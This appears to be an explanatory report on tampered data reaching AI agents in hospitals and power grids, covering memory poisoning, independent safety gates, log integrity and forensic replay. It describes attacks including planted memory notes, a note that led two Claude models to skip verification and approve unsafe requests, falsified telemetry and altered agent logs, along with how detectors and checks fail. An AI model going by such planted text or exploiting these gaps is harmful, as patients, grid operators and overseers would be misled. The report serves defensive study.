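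In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan proposes a scheme for the security company Forcepoint that combines several clues into a risk score for each new memory. The score rises by 30 points for phrases such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar contact or supplier, 40 for a contradiction with an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as payment details. The scheme also records each memory's source and whether a user has confirmed it. When two memories conflict, the software holds the new one until a user confirms it.

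The false note that a patient on warfarin has stopped taking amiodarone contains no suspicious phrase or new contact. It would score 40 points for contradicting the medication list and another 20 because a hospital would presumably treat medicines as sensitive. Faizan's example labels a score of 70 as high risk, so 60 would at least stand out. But a true note that the patient had stopped the drug would also score 60, and patients' medicines change often. A nurse or pharmacist would see two conflicting entries and have to find out which was right. If the attacker had also altered the medication list, the entries would not conflict.

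Faizan reports no measurements of how well the scheme works. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change how an agent treats a false memory that gets through.

Provenance can also influence which memories the agent retrieves. In the software that Karunanidhi tested, a memory ranks higher if it resembles the question and lower if it came from an untrusted channel, such as a web page. The original penalty was too small to make a detectable difference. A larger penalty subtracted 0.245 points from an untrusted memory's score, to which similarity could add at most 0.45. With everything else equal, an untrusted memory with a similarity of 0.9 then ranked below a trusted one with a similarity of 0.4.

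When most of the untrusted memories were harmless, the larger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. When the evidence the agent needed had come through an untrusted channel, the agent retrieved none of it for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. A hospital could easily face the second situation, because letters and faxes from other clinics arrive from outside and often contain facts that nobody else has recorded. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, but has not built this.

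Other experiments look better partly because the poisoned data is the same data that arrives through the untrusted channel. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a provenance check cut the success rate of planted instructions from about 80% to zero because it scored every planted entry below the trust threshold for entering memory. The software in *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) keeps a trust score for each agent that writes to a shared memory. When an agent behaved well at first and then wrote contradictory content, its score fell by 72%. The score fell gradually, so some false entries would probably get in before it was low enough to matter.

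A language model asked to judge trustworthiness can accept poisoned data or reject too much. In the trust check by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 54 poisoned entries, while GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates and left the memory empty.

### One model against others

If several models receive the same case and one gives a different answer, that model may have learned from poisoned data. MEDLEY, a proposal for hospitals by Abtahi and colleagues, is based on this idea. It runs models from different vendors alongside earlier versions of the same model and shows clinicians where the models disagree instead of reducing the answers to one.

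Even expert radiologists disagree in 3% to 5% of cases, according to the paper. If models disagreed on 4% of 1,000 scans a day, staff would have 40 cases to review daily, nearly all of them normal disagreements. MEDLEY would therefore first measure how often the models usually disagree and then look for changes in the pattern, such as a sudden rise in one group of patients. If all the current models agree but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from all the others, staff should investigate it.

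Abtahi and colleagues have not validated the scheme or measured how many alarms it would raise, how much of clinicians' time it would take or how often it would be wrong. The scheme also works only if the models have different weaknesses, but models trained on the same public text may share a backdoor. The scheme does not protect against false context data, because that would mislead all the models alike.

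*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) tested comparison between models on a simulated rural grid. The researchers inserted errors into the messages of three AI agents, which respectively forecast demand and solar and wind output, estimated voltages, and controlled batteries and generation. Their checker compared each message with the measurements and a model of the grid. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 81% of the faulty messages. A rival method recalculated the answers using separately trained copies of the forecasting and estimation models and repeated samples from the dispatch agent. It caught 68%, or 86% once the researchers specified how large an error had to be to matter.

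The physics-based checker was better at judging voltages and control actions, while the copies were better at forecasts. The checker mostly missed replayed messages and slow drifts. It caught 27% of the largest drifts in the test, while the best rival caught all of them at the same false-alarm rate. But copies that learn from the same data also share mistakes, and they flagged only 19% of the load-forecast errors that the forecasting agent made by itself.

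The checker identified the agent responsible in 82% of the time steps with an inserted error, which would help staff decide where to look. It was less precise about individual values: when the researchers set it to flag 5% of sound values, it flagged 17% of the sound values that appeared alongside an error. Bahi and Masrur inserted faults, not attacks, and did not falsify any measurements. False telemetry could mislead both the agents and the checker, as in Xia's experiment.

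### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 records, of which 10 are tampered, with a test that catches 99% of tampered records and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered records | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Genuine records | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

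Staff would get about 110 alarms, and only one in 11 would be true. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take more than 27 hours. If no one had tampered with any records, the hospital would still get 100 alarms, so the number of alarms alone would be weak evidence of tampering.

A second test with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged records, would leave about ten true alarms and one false alarm. This works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A mislabelled blood tube, for example, could cause a false alarm in both a delta check and a comparison with the patient's other results.

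In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested how well a detector could tell attacks from normal activity in agents with persistent memory. The detector searched an agent's log for a memory retrieval followed by a sent email. When the attacker's address was available only through a logged memory search, every successful attack left this pattern, but so did harmless tasks such as looking up a colleague's address and writing to them. The detector flagged 25% to 58% of harmless sessions, depending on the test conditions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks.

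The recipient check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the recipient and pattern checks together still flagged 45%. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter.

A log of tool calls may also lack the necessary evidence, because it does not show memories that the agent's software adds to the context without the model calling a tool. In a version of the MINJA attack built this way, none of the 141 successful attacks left the pattern. A hospital can fix this by having the software record every retrieval, but it would still have to deal with the false alarms.

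### Faults and mistakes that look like attacks

All of these tests detect a mismatch, and most mismatches have ordinary causes:

| Ordinary cause | What staff see | Attack that looks the same | A first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor drifts with age | A reading moves slowly away from normal | Slow false data injection | Measure the same quantity with a calibrated instrument |
| A communications fault freezes a reading | The value stops changing | Replay of old data | Ask the field device for a fresh reading |
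| A new gateway averages readings before sending them | The measurements contain too little noise | Forged measurements from a neural network | Look for recent equipment changes |
| Someone forgets to record a switched line | Flows no longer fit the network model | False telemetry or an edited network record | Confirm the switch position on site |
| Staff swap two blood tubes | One patient's result jumps | An altered result | Take a new sample |
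| Doctors adopt a new guideline | Current and older models disagree | A poisoned model update | Compare the answers with the new guideline |

The last column helps staff find out whether the data are wrong, but not whether someone tampered with them. A calibrated instrument will show that a meter reads 5% high, but the meter could have aged or someone could have changed its settings.

Staff who usually trace alarms to harmless causes will reasonably expect the next cause to be harmless too, much as staff at the smaller Polish heating plant blamed a contractor. A monitoring team can reduce the risk of overlooking tampering by keeping each alarm open until its cause is confirmed and recorded, so that a guess such as "probably the sensor" isn't enough to close it.

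### How long could tampering go unnoticed?

Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical attacks and estimate how long each would go undetected. They estimate 6 to 12 months for only two, the attacks on a radiology model and on a language model that advises clinicians. They estimate 3 to 6 months for an attack on an operating-room scheduler and more than a year for the other five, including 3 to 5 years for one on organ allocation. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a general range of 6 to 24 months.

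The paper's summary of results lists the delay next to its experimental findings, but nobody timed the detection of a real or simulated attack. The delay is a judgement about how long the damage might be mistaken for normal variation, the effect of a model update or a known disparity in care. These are sensible reasons to expect a delay, but they don't establish how many months it would last.

The delay depends heavily on how many cases staff can compare. In the earlier example, a doubled dose raised the rate of serious bleeding from 2% to 4%. A hospital that watched this rate and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm would need about 400 patients for an 80% chance of noticing the change. A ward that treats 50 such patients a year would need eight years, while a hospital group that treats 800 would need six months. A direct comparison can be much faster, since repeating one blood test on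 a separate system could expose a false result the same day.

Real cases vary just as widely in duration. The frozen tie-line readings in Germany misled controllers for more than a day, and the alleged changes to transplant records in Houston went on for about a year. Neither case involved AI, and their durations are known only because someone eventually noticed the problem.

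## Can an independent check stop an action based on false data?

Before an agent acts, another model may review the proposed action, a calculation may test it against safety limits, or a person may have to approve it. A check that uses the same false data as the agent will usually reach the same conclusion, however careful it is. For example, a dosing program given a false creatinine of 1.2 calculates the same wrong dose as the agent. Xia calls this shared-evidence failure.

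### Why a second opinion on the same data adds little

If an analyser gives a wrong result for one sample in 100, three AI models that read its results will all be wrong for that sample. If three separate analysers with the same error rate tested each sample, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong only once in a million samples. The doctor sees three matching reports in both cases, so their agreement doesn't show whether the checks were independent.

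Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method can reliably tell these situations apart using only the reports. Bara also had a language model write reports about invented evidence, then combined them as if each report were new evidence. With one report on a single source, the stated range contained the true value in 94.0% of the resulting estimates, but with 32 reports on that source, this fell to 26.3%. Removing reports that look alike doesn't solve the problem. One such filter responded strongly to differences in how the reports presented the evidence, but hardly at all when the true number of sources quadrupled.

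Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured how much a second check helps when an agent's data may be out of date. Their simulated agents restarted computing jobs, changed access rights and altered databases. An action went ahead only if two checks approved it. The first check always used data from the same origin as the agent's, while the second varied. These are the shares of unsafe actions that passed both checks:

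| Second check | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source cut unsafe approvals by 41 percentage points, compared with 11 for changing the model. The independent source helped most when only the shared data were out of date, reducing unsafe approvals from 81.7% to 7.3% with two different models. When every source was faulty, 41.4% of unsafe actions still passed.

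The checkers were small models that made many mistakes, so the exact rates would not apply to a hospital or control room. They also blocked much useful work. With a different model and an independent source, the agents safely completed 27.5% of tasks, down from 55.7% with no check. In a separate test on financial tables, the independent source did not help because the checkers were too poor at the task to use it.

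A different model can still help catch errors in reasoning. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself. But a second model that receives the same altered scan also lacks access to the original.

### A fourth meter

In the earlier example, an attacker made three equally accurate meters on one power line read 130 MW when the true flow was 100 MW. Suppose the utility adds a fourth, equally accurate meter that the attacker cannot reach, and it reads 100 MW.

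If the state estimator simply includes the new reading, the estimate becomes the average of the four:

$$\frac{130 + 130 + 130 + 100}{4} = 122.5 \text{ MW}$$

The line can safely carry 120 MW, so the software still reports an overload and may cut cheap generation unnecessarily. Bad-data detection raises an alarm because $J$ is 27, above the 1% threshold of 11.3 for four meters. But the accurate meter again has the largest residual, so software that discards its reading would return to an estimate of 130 MW.

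The utility can instead use the fourth meter to check the claim that justifies the action. The agent wants to cut generation because the line supposedly carries more than 120 MW. The independent meter reads 100 MW, so the software stops the action and alerts an operator. The same method works in the more dangerous case, where the true flow is 130 MW and three false readings of 100 MW hide an overload. The independent meter shows the 130 MW flow, whereas the average of all four meters would be 107.5 MW, which looks safe.

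An operator cannot tell from the four numbers which meter is right. The method depends on knowing that the attacker could not have reached the fourth meter. If that meter had drifted, the same rule would block a sound action, so the operator has to investigate the mismatch before deciding which reading to trust.

### Smart meters and a small trial step

Xia built a safety gate on this principle and tested it on the near-limit solar requests described earlier, including the attack that falsified all the solar telemetry. To the standard check, a power-flow calculation with bad-data detection, the gate adds readings from four smart meters, whose data reach the utility through a separate channel. At each one, it tests whether

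$$\text{measured voltage} + \text{predicted rise} \le \text{limit}$$

The predicted rise is the voltage increase that the requested export should cause. The gate chooses the meters where this rise is largest. Choosing those with the highest estimated voltage would be less safe, because false telemetry can lower the estimate where it matters most. If any of the four sums exceeds the limit, the gate rejects the request and refers it to an operator.

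Finally, the gate can test the operator's model of the network by allowing a quarter or half of the requested increase and comparing the actual change in voltage with the prediction.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard check | 95% | 3% |
| Standard check with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Solar voltages read again through the same channel and tested against the limit | 82% | 18% |
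| Smart meters compared with the state estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters tested against the limit | 3.2% | 21% |
| Smart meters tested against the limit, plus a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Reading the solar voltages again helped little because the attacker could falsify the second reading too. Comparing the smart meter readings with the estimate also helped little, since the attacker could keep the difference within the meters' normal error. Attacks adapted to the full gate were more successful and got 20% of unsafe requests through.

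Every request in the test was close to the limit, so the 22% rejection rate for safe requests would not apply to everything a utility does. Comparing smart meter readings with the limit rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of it, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. A utility could therefore use the extra check only for requests close to the limit.

Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals but causes more false rejections, because each added meter is another chance for ordinary meter error to cross the limit. With one smart meter, the full gate approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With 16, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and rejected 37% of safe ones.

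Xia also fed the same four readings into the state estimator, as in the first version of the fourth-meter example. When both methods were tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimator approved 31.9% of unsafe requests and the direct test approved 8.4%. The new readings typically moved the estimate only 16% of the way back to the true value. Giving all solar telemetry much less weight cut the estimator's approval rate for unsafe requests to 10.4%, but engineers would have to know in advance which channel to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the requesting systems, the reweighted estimator did better than the direct test.

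The smart meters were independent of the solar telemetry but not of the utility's records. If the records list a solar system on the wrong phase, they may also list the nearby meter on the wrong phase. The full gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests in such cases, down from 42% with the standard check.

Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes. That is fast enough to check a request to export more solar power, but too slow to check the data used by the automatic controller that recalculates an area's balance every few seconds. Catching a false tie-line reading would require an independent source that reports within a few seconds.

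### Do agents check for themselves?

Xia then had three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) decide on the requests. The models could run the state estimator and the power-flow calculation, read smart meters and try a small step, but nobody told them to verify the estimate. During attacks, a simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request.

The models did much better. They consulted the smart meters in 89% to 100% of cases and caused no violations in 174 decisions on unsafe requests with false telemetry. When the meters disagreed with the estimate, they reduced the request, rejected it or referred it to a person. But because of this caution, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the additional solar power that would have been safe, compared with 96% for the script combined with Xia's gate.

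A planted note saying that verification was unnecessary made Haiku and Sonnet less careful but did not mislead Opus. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters at the requesting solar systems but none where the voltage would rise most.

Writing the checking procedure into the prompt prevented the violations caused by the note, but Opus caused a very small violation under a subtler attack. With wrong phase records, the three models' violations went from five to seven out of 69, a difference that could be chance. A script that followed the written procedure exactly also failed in 6 of 23 such cases, because rules simple enough for a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests. Applying the gate to the decisions the models had made without instructions would have reduced their violations from eight to one.

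In a second trial, Haiku and Sonnet could use the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Xia then required the gate's approval before any action could go ahead, but violations did not fall. Out of 164 unsafe cases, Haiku had 10 violations when the gate was optional and 12 when it was mandatory, while Sonnet had 11 when it was optional and 14 when it was mandatory. These differences could also be due to chance. Nearly all the violations were errors by the gate, mostly caused by wrong phase records.

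Requiring the gate would matter more for an agent that might skip it. A script that never used the gate caused 72 violations when it was optional and none when it was mandatory, but the requirement also blocked all of the script's safe requests. The trials covered one company's models, with 50 cases for most conditions, and the attackers did not adapt to the models' checks.

Weaker agents may fail to act on good evidence. Zheng and colleagues gave two small models independent data after the models had proposed unsafe actions, then let each try once more. About 70% of the revised proposals were still unsafe. Having an agent check independent data is therefore a poor substitute for software that can block the action.

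That software also has to check at the moment of the action, because data can change after an earlier check. In 36 runs of a test on a working database, Zheng and colleagues had another program change the data between the check and the action. Every method that relied only on earlier checks let through the same 12 unsafe actions. When the database tested all the safety conditions in the same operation that carried out the action, no unsafe actions occurred in 216 runs of all kinds, and the agents safely completed 81% of tasks.

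A hospital could use this method to make sure that an order still matches the latest creatinine result at the moment the record system saves it, but this would not show that the result was correct. A power grid is harder to protect this way because software can briefly lock a database but cannot stop the voltage from changing.

### Second checks in a hospital

Hospitals already have checks that could expose a false result, but each one covers a different part of the chain. For the man with the blood clot, whose true creatinine of 2.4 became 1.2, they would work as follows:

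| Check | When it would expose the error | When it would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the record with the laboratory's own copy | Someone changed the value after it left the laboratory's system | Someone changed it at the analyser or in the laboratory's system |
| Test a new sample on a separate analyser and read the result from its display | The first value was wrong, wherever the change happened | The same fault affects both analysers |
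| Ask a pharmacist to review the order | The pharmacist knows about his kidney disease or sees signs of it elsewhere | The pharmacist relies on the creatinine in the record |
| Set a hard dose limit | The false value leads to an extreme dose | The wrong dose is normal for other patients |

Comparing the record with the laboratory's copy is probably the easiest check, because software could do it for every result before an agent uses it. Testing a new sample gives stronger evidence but takes time, and staff need a rule for how large a difference is suspicious. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, based such limits on the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes between patients' consecutive results, so about one in ten pairs from similar patients would fall outside them. Samples taken minutes apart should differ less,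 so a hospital could use tighter limits for an immediate repeat.

Laboratories have another independent channel for the most dangerous results. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* say that a person should validate critical values and report them to the clinician immediately. Suppose the laboratory treats potassium above 6.0 as critical, and an attacker changes a result of 6.1 to 4.1 on its way to the patient record. The laboratory's call to the ward would expose the change. If the attacker changed the result at the analyser instead, the laboratory would see a normal value and not call.

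Pharmacists can catch errors that software misses. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists at a Chinese infusion-preparation centre rechecked prescriptions that review software had approved. They found 400 improper prescriptions among 39,810 (1.0%), compared with 94 among 39,798 (0.24%) in the control group. The study can't show how many errors the pharmacists also missed. A careful reader could recognise the errors they found, such as a wrong drug or diluent, but not a dose that matches a false creatinine value.

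A check by a second person is often a weaker safeguard than hospital rules suggest. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals widely require two nurses to check a medicine, but that the nurses often don't check independently, or skip the check when they are busy. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites an earlier review that did not find double-checking effective at reducing errors in giving medicines, but adds that poor reporting of how well nurses followed the procedure may partly explain the result.

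In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated task with planted errors. 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record. When they had to double-check the medicine, they typically completed one of seven steps. Comparing the drug, wristband and record could have revealed those errors, but there may be nothing at the bedside to contradict a false creatinine result.

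A hard dose limit can block a dangerous order even if no one notices the error. In the earlier example of a weight entered in pounds, the software recommended 154 milligrams of enoxaparin every 12 hours. A limit of 150 milligrams per dose would have blocked that order. It would have allowed the dose based on the false creatinine value, 70 milligrams every 12 hours, because that is a normal dose for a patient with healthy kidneys. The limit would also block the correct dose for a patient who really weighed 154 kilograms, so staff would need a way to override it.

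American hospitals can test such limits and warnings with a tool from the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation. According to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, the tool uses simulated patients and orders to measure how well a hospital's software warns clinicians about possible harm. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) used the tool to compare a product's original design with the versions that hospitals had installed. A good score would not show that a hospital could detect altered records, because the tool tests the response to a harmful order and does not check whether the patient's data are true.

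### What a signature proves

A digital signature can show that a reading has not changed since a particular device signed it. The device uses its secret key to calculate a code from the reading. The receiver uses the matching public key to check that the code matches the reading and was made with that device's key. If someone changes 100 MW to 130 MW on the way to the control centre, the check fails.

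If someone changes the meter's scaling so that it wrongly reads 130 MW, the meter signs 130 and the signature is valid. A valid signature therefore proves which meter sent the reading and that nobody changed it in transit, but not that the reading is correct. If an attacker steals the key, the signature no longer proves even where the reading came from. An attacker could also replay old readings, whose signatures remain valid, much as Stuxnet replayed recorded ones. To prevent this, the signed message has to include the time or a serial number, and the receiver has to check it.

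People with legitimate access can also sign false data. In the Houston transplant case, a signature could have confirmed only whose account the entries came from.

Provenance labels allow a gate to detect that two solar readings came through the same cloud service and should not count as independent confirmation. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating all checks that share a source as one, even if different models perform them. In their experiment, however, they gave the gate correct information about shared sources and built no protection against forged labels. Software outside the model should verify the labels, because language models can mistake forged sources for real ones.

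A second report can add information even when it shares a source with the first. Two radiologists who read the same scan may each notice something the other missed. Bara points out that provenance can show that reports share a source, but not how much new information each one adds. A gate still needs a rule for judging how much each report adds.

### What governments advise, and what is binding

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. In it, they state that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property.

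The document does not rule out AI that controls equipment, but it advises operators to limit such control unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. It recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. It also tells operators to decide in advance when to stop using the AI, and to keep conventional automation or manual control ready to take over. Staff have to practise operating the equipment by hand, or they may lose the skill they would need in a failure.

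Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more restrictive advice on AI agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, an agent should not dispatch power or order a blood thinner by itself. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. That rule would not catch a well-made false reading, because the reading would give the agent no reason to be uncertain.

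The same document recommends checking critical outputs against multiple sources, which fits the evidence from Xia and from Zheng and colleagues. It also recommends redundant agents that check one another, but doesn't say they should read different data. In a control room where every agent receives the same false telemetry, these checks would provide little protection. For high-stakes actions, the document calls for agreement among several agents and a person's approval, but that person would also need a separate source of data.

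The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, considers such safeguards insufficient. It argues that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from untrusted data, and advises against using agents in critical infrastructure at all. It also doubts that human oversight can compensate, because tired or hurried people approve requests without examining them. Its evidence is an attack on coding agents through planted instructions, which doesn't show how well an independent meter or a hard limit would work. However, the note that misled two of the Claude models supports the institute's central concern.

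Neither government document is binding. CISA states that every action under the December guidance is voluntary and that the guidance does not replace existing legal duties. The law firm Mayer Brown reaches a similar conclusion about the May guidance in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), but expects the guidance could influence regulators and industry standards. Existing rules, such as NERC's mandatory standard for tie-line readings, apply whether or not an operator uses AI.

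A utility or hospital can make some of the advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors of operational technology to disclose the AI in their products, and says operators should be able to switch AI features off when they choose.

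## What evidence shows that data were tampered with, and by whom?

Suppose the man with the blood clot starts to bleed, and a pharmacist notices that his recorded creatinine of 1.2 doesn't fit what she remembers from last month. A doubt like hers, or an alarm, can start an investigation. The investigator then has four things to establish, and each needs different evidence:

| What to establish | Main evidence | Innocent explanation to rule out |
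|---|---|---|
| The value differs from its source | The analyser's own log and saved copies of messages | A unit conversion, a legitimate correction or a second sample |
| The difference changed the decision | The exact data the agent received, repeated runs with the true value, and the doctor's order | The agent or the doctor would have chosen the same dose anyway |
| Someone changed it deliberately | Several changes that serve one purpose, attempts to hide them, messages about them | A typing error or a software fault |
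| A particular person did it | Login, workstation and door records that agree with one another | A shared or stolen password |

Good records can show that a value changed and what effect the change had. Intent and identity are harder to prove because computers record which account took an action, but not who was using it or why. Xia notes that sabotage and a typing error can leave the same entry in grid records. Even an admission may leave intent in dispute. The Houston transplant surgeon reportedly admitted altering records, but the surgeon's lawyer says it was done in good faith.

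### What must exist before anything goes wrong

Investigators can't recreate most of this evidence afterwards, so the hospital or utility has to be saving it already:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Source-device log | What the analyser or meter measured |
| Copies of messages between systems | Where along the chain the value changed |
| Database audit trail | Which account changed an entry, when, and what the entry was before |
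| Synchronised clocks | The order of events in different systems |
| The agent's exact context | What the agent received, including retrieved notes and documents |
| Model and prompt versions | Which system to run again |
| Log of memory writes | When a note entered the agent's memory, and from which session or document |
| Training-data manifest (a list of all files with their sources and dates) | Whether a suspicious example was in the training data, and which models learned from it |

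Clock errors are easy to overlook, and they can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose someone changes the result at 06:50, five minutes after the agent read it, but the patient record's clock runs ten minutes slow. The audit trail will date the change to 06:40, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent used the false value. The saved context would expose the mistake because it would contain 2.4, the value before the change.

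CISA advises operators of industrial equipment to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs. If an agent works under a nurse's login, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the nurse or the agent changed a record.

Saved context also creates a privacy problem, because it copies parts of patients' records. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, erases the contents of old log entries but keeps a code calculated from them, so auditors can still check the log for changes. But nobody could re-run the agent from such a log, so a hospital has to keep the full context for as long as tampering might plausibly go unnoticed.

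### What a hash-chained log can and cannot show

An intruder who can alter a patient's record may also be able to alter the log. Hash chains make such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. In a hash-chained log, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\; i,\; r_i)$$

- $r_i$ is the content of entry number $i$.
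- $h_{i-1}$ is the code of the previous entry.
- $H$ is the hash function, and $h_i$ is the new code.

Suppose entry 57 records a creatinine of 2.4 and someone changes it to 1.2. The entry no longer matches its stored code. If the intruder replaces that code too, entry 58 no longer matches its own code, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every later code, and the chain would look intact. An outside party must hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of a code made before the change, to expose this. If an auditor received the code for entry 60 yesterday, it will differ from the code for entry 60 in the rewritten log.

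A hash chain protects log entries only after the software has written them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the software that runs an AI agent, calls its tools and writes its log. They made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. All 28 false logs passed the hash chain's verification.

An omission from a log can be as hard to interpret as a false entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's log passes every check and lists three outgoing emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the question open until another record shows who sent it.

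The gateway could expose the gap because the agent's software did not write the gateway's log. Dai and colleagues built a similar record, a ledger of everything that passed between the model and the agent software. Comparing each log with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 sound ones. Careful reading without the ledger did much worse in an earlier test. The AI reader that best distinguished altered logs from sound ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the sound ones. Human readers, judging by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

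The ledger also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. Nobody had planted these gaps, so an investigator should not treat every missing entry as a sign of tampering. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

These experiments used coding tasks, but a hospital could apply the same idea by having the patient-record system log everything it sends to the agent. That log would confirm that the agent received 1.2, but not that the true value was 2.4.

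### The creatinine case as an investigation

In the case of the man with the blood clot, the investigator finds four values. The clocks agree, and the interface software kept a copy of the outgoing message to the patient record.

| Record | Time | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser's log | 06:10 | 2.4 |
| Interface software's copy | 06:12 | 2.4 |
| Agent's saved context | 06:45 | 1.2 |
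| Patient record | During the investigation | 1.2 |

The value changed after the interface software sent it and before the agent read it. The outgoing message was correct, so a faulty translation rule in the interface is not the cause. The remaining possibilities are a fault when the record system imported the message, a correction that someone entered through a login, and a direct edit of the database. An entry in the audit trail would point to a login. If there is no entry, the investigator has to consider the other two causes and whether someone deleted the entry.

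The two values of 2.4 come from one analyser, so they don't prove that the man's creatinine was 2.4. Staff could have mislabelled the tube. If the laboratory still has the sample, it can check the label and rerun the sample on another machine.

Next, investigators have to find out whether the false value changed the agent's advice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading the log is not enough to tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. Investigators should restore the agent to the moment before the decision, change only the suspected data and let the agent continue.

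For the creatinine case, this means restoring the same model, prompt and context, and running the agent with 1.2 and with 2.4. The runs with 1.2 are a control. If the agent's advice in these runs differs from its original advice, the procedure itself may be responsible. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' mistakes, uses such a control by repeating the original action through the same procedure as the corrected one.

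The investigator also has to correct every value calculated from the false one. If the context lists a creatinine clearance of 53, the investigator must change it to 26, or the agent will receive a contradictory record that never existed. The agent must also be able to search again, since the true creatinine result of 2.4 might have led it to look up guidance on kidney failure.

Suppose 20 runs with each value give these results:

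| Creatinine in the context | Full dose recommended | Reduced dose recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 2 | 18 |

The agent recommended the full dose in 95% of runs with the false value and in 10% of runs with the true value. So in at least 89% of cases (85 of 95) where the agent recommends the full dose given the false value, it would have recommended the reduced dose given the true one. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of these rates, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

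### Why one re-run is not enough

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same context can lead to different advice. If an agent ignored creatinine and picked one of the two doses by tossing a coin, a single run with each value would still show the expected change, from the full to the reduced dose, one time in four. The chance of that agent producing results at least as one-sided as those in the table would be about four in a billion.

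Developers can turn most of this randomness off, but models that run on a provider's shared computers still give varying outputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that these computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together. It therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the agent's original actions. A local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time and used a fixed starting point for its random numbers.

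A restored copy can also be wrong even when restoring the same state again gives the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated working environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. An investigator should therefore compare restored runs with the original, not only with each other.

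That experiment used no language model, and the task's final result was the same in every case. It shows that a restored copy can differ from the original, but not how often this would change an agent's advice.

### What the investigation leaves open

The records prove that the value changed either on its way to the patient record or once it was there, and the re-runs show that the change very likely altered the agent's advice. The doctor's decision needs separate evidence, because the doctor also saw 1.2 and might have ordered the full dose without asking the agent. The order's timestamp and the doctor's own account can help establish whether the agent's advice influenced the order.

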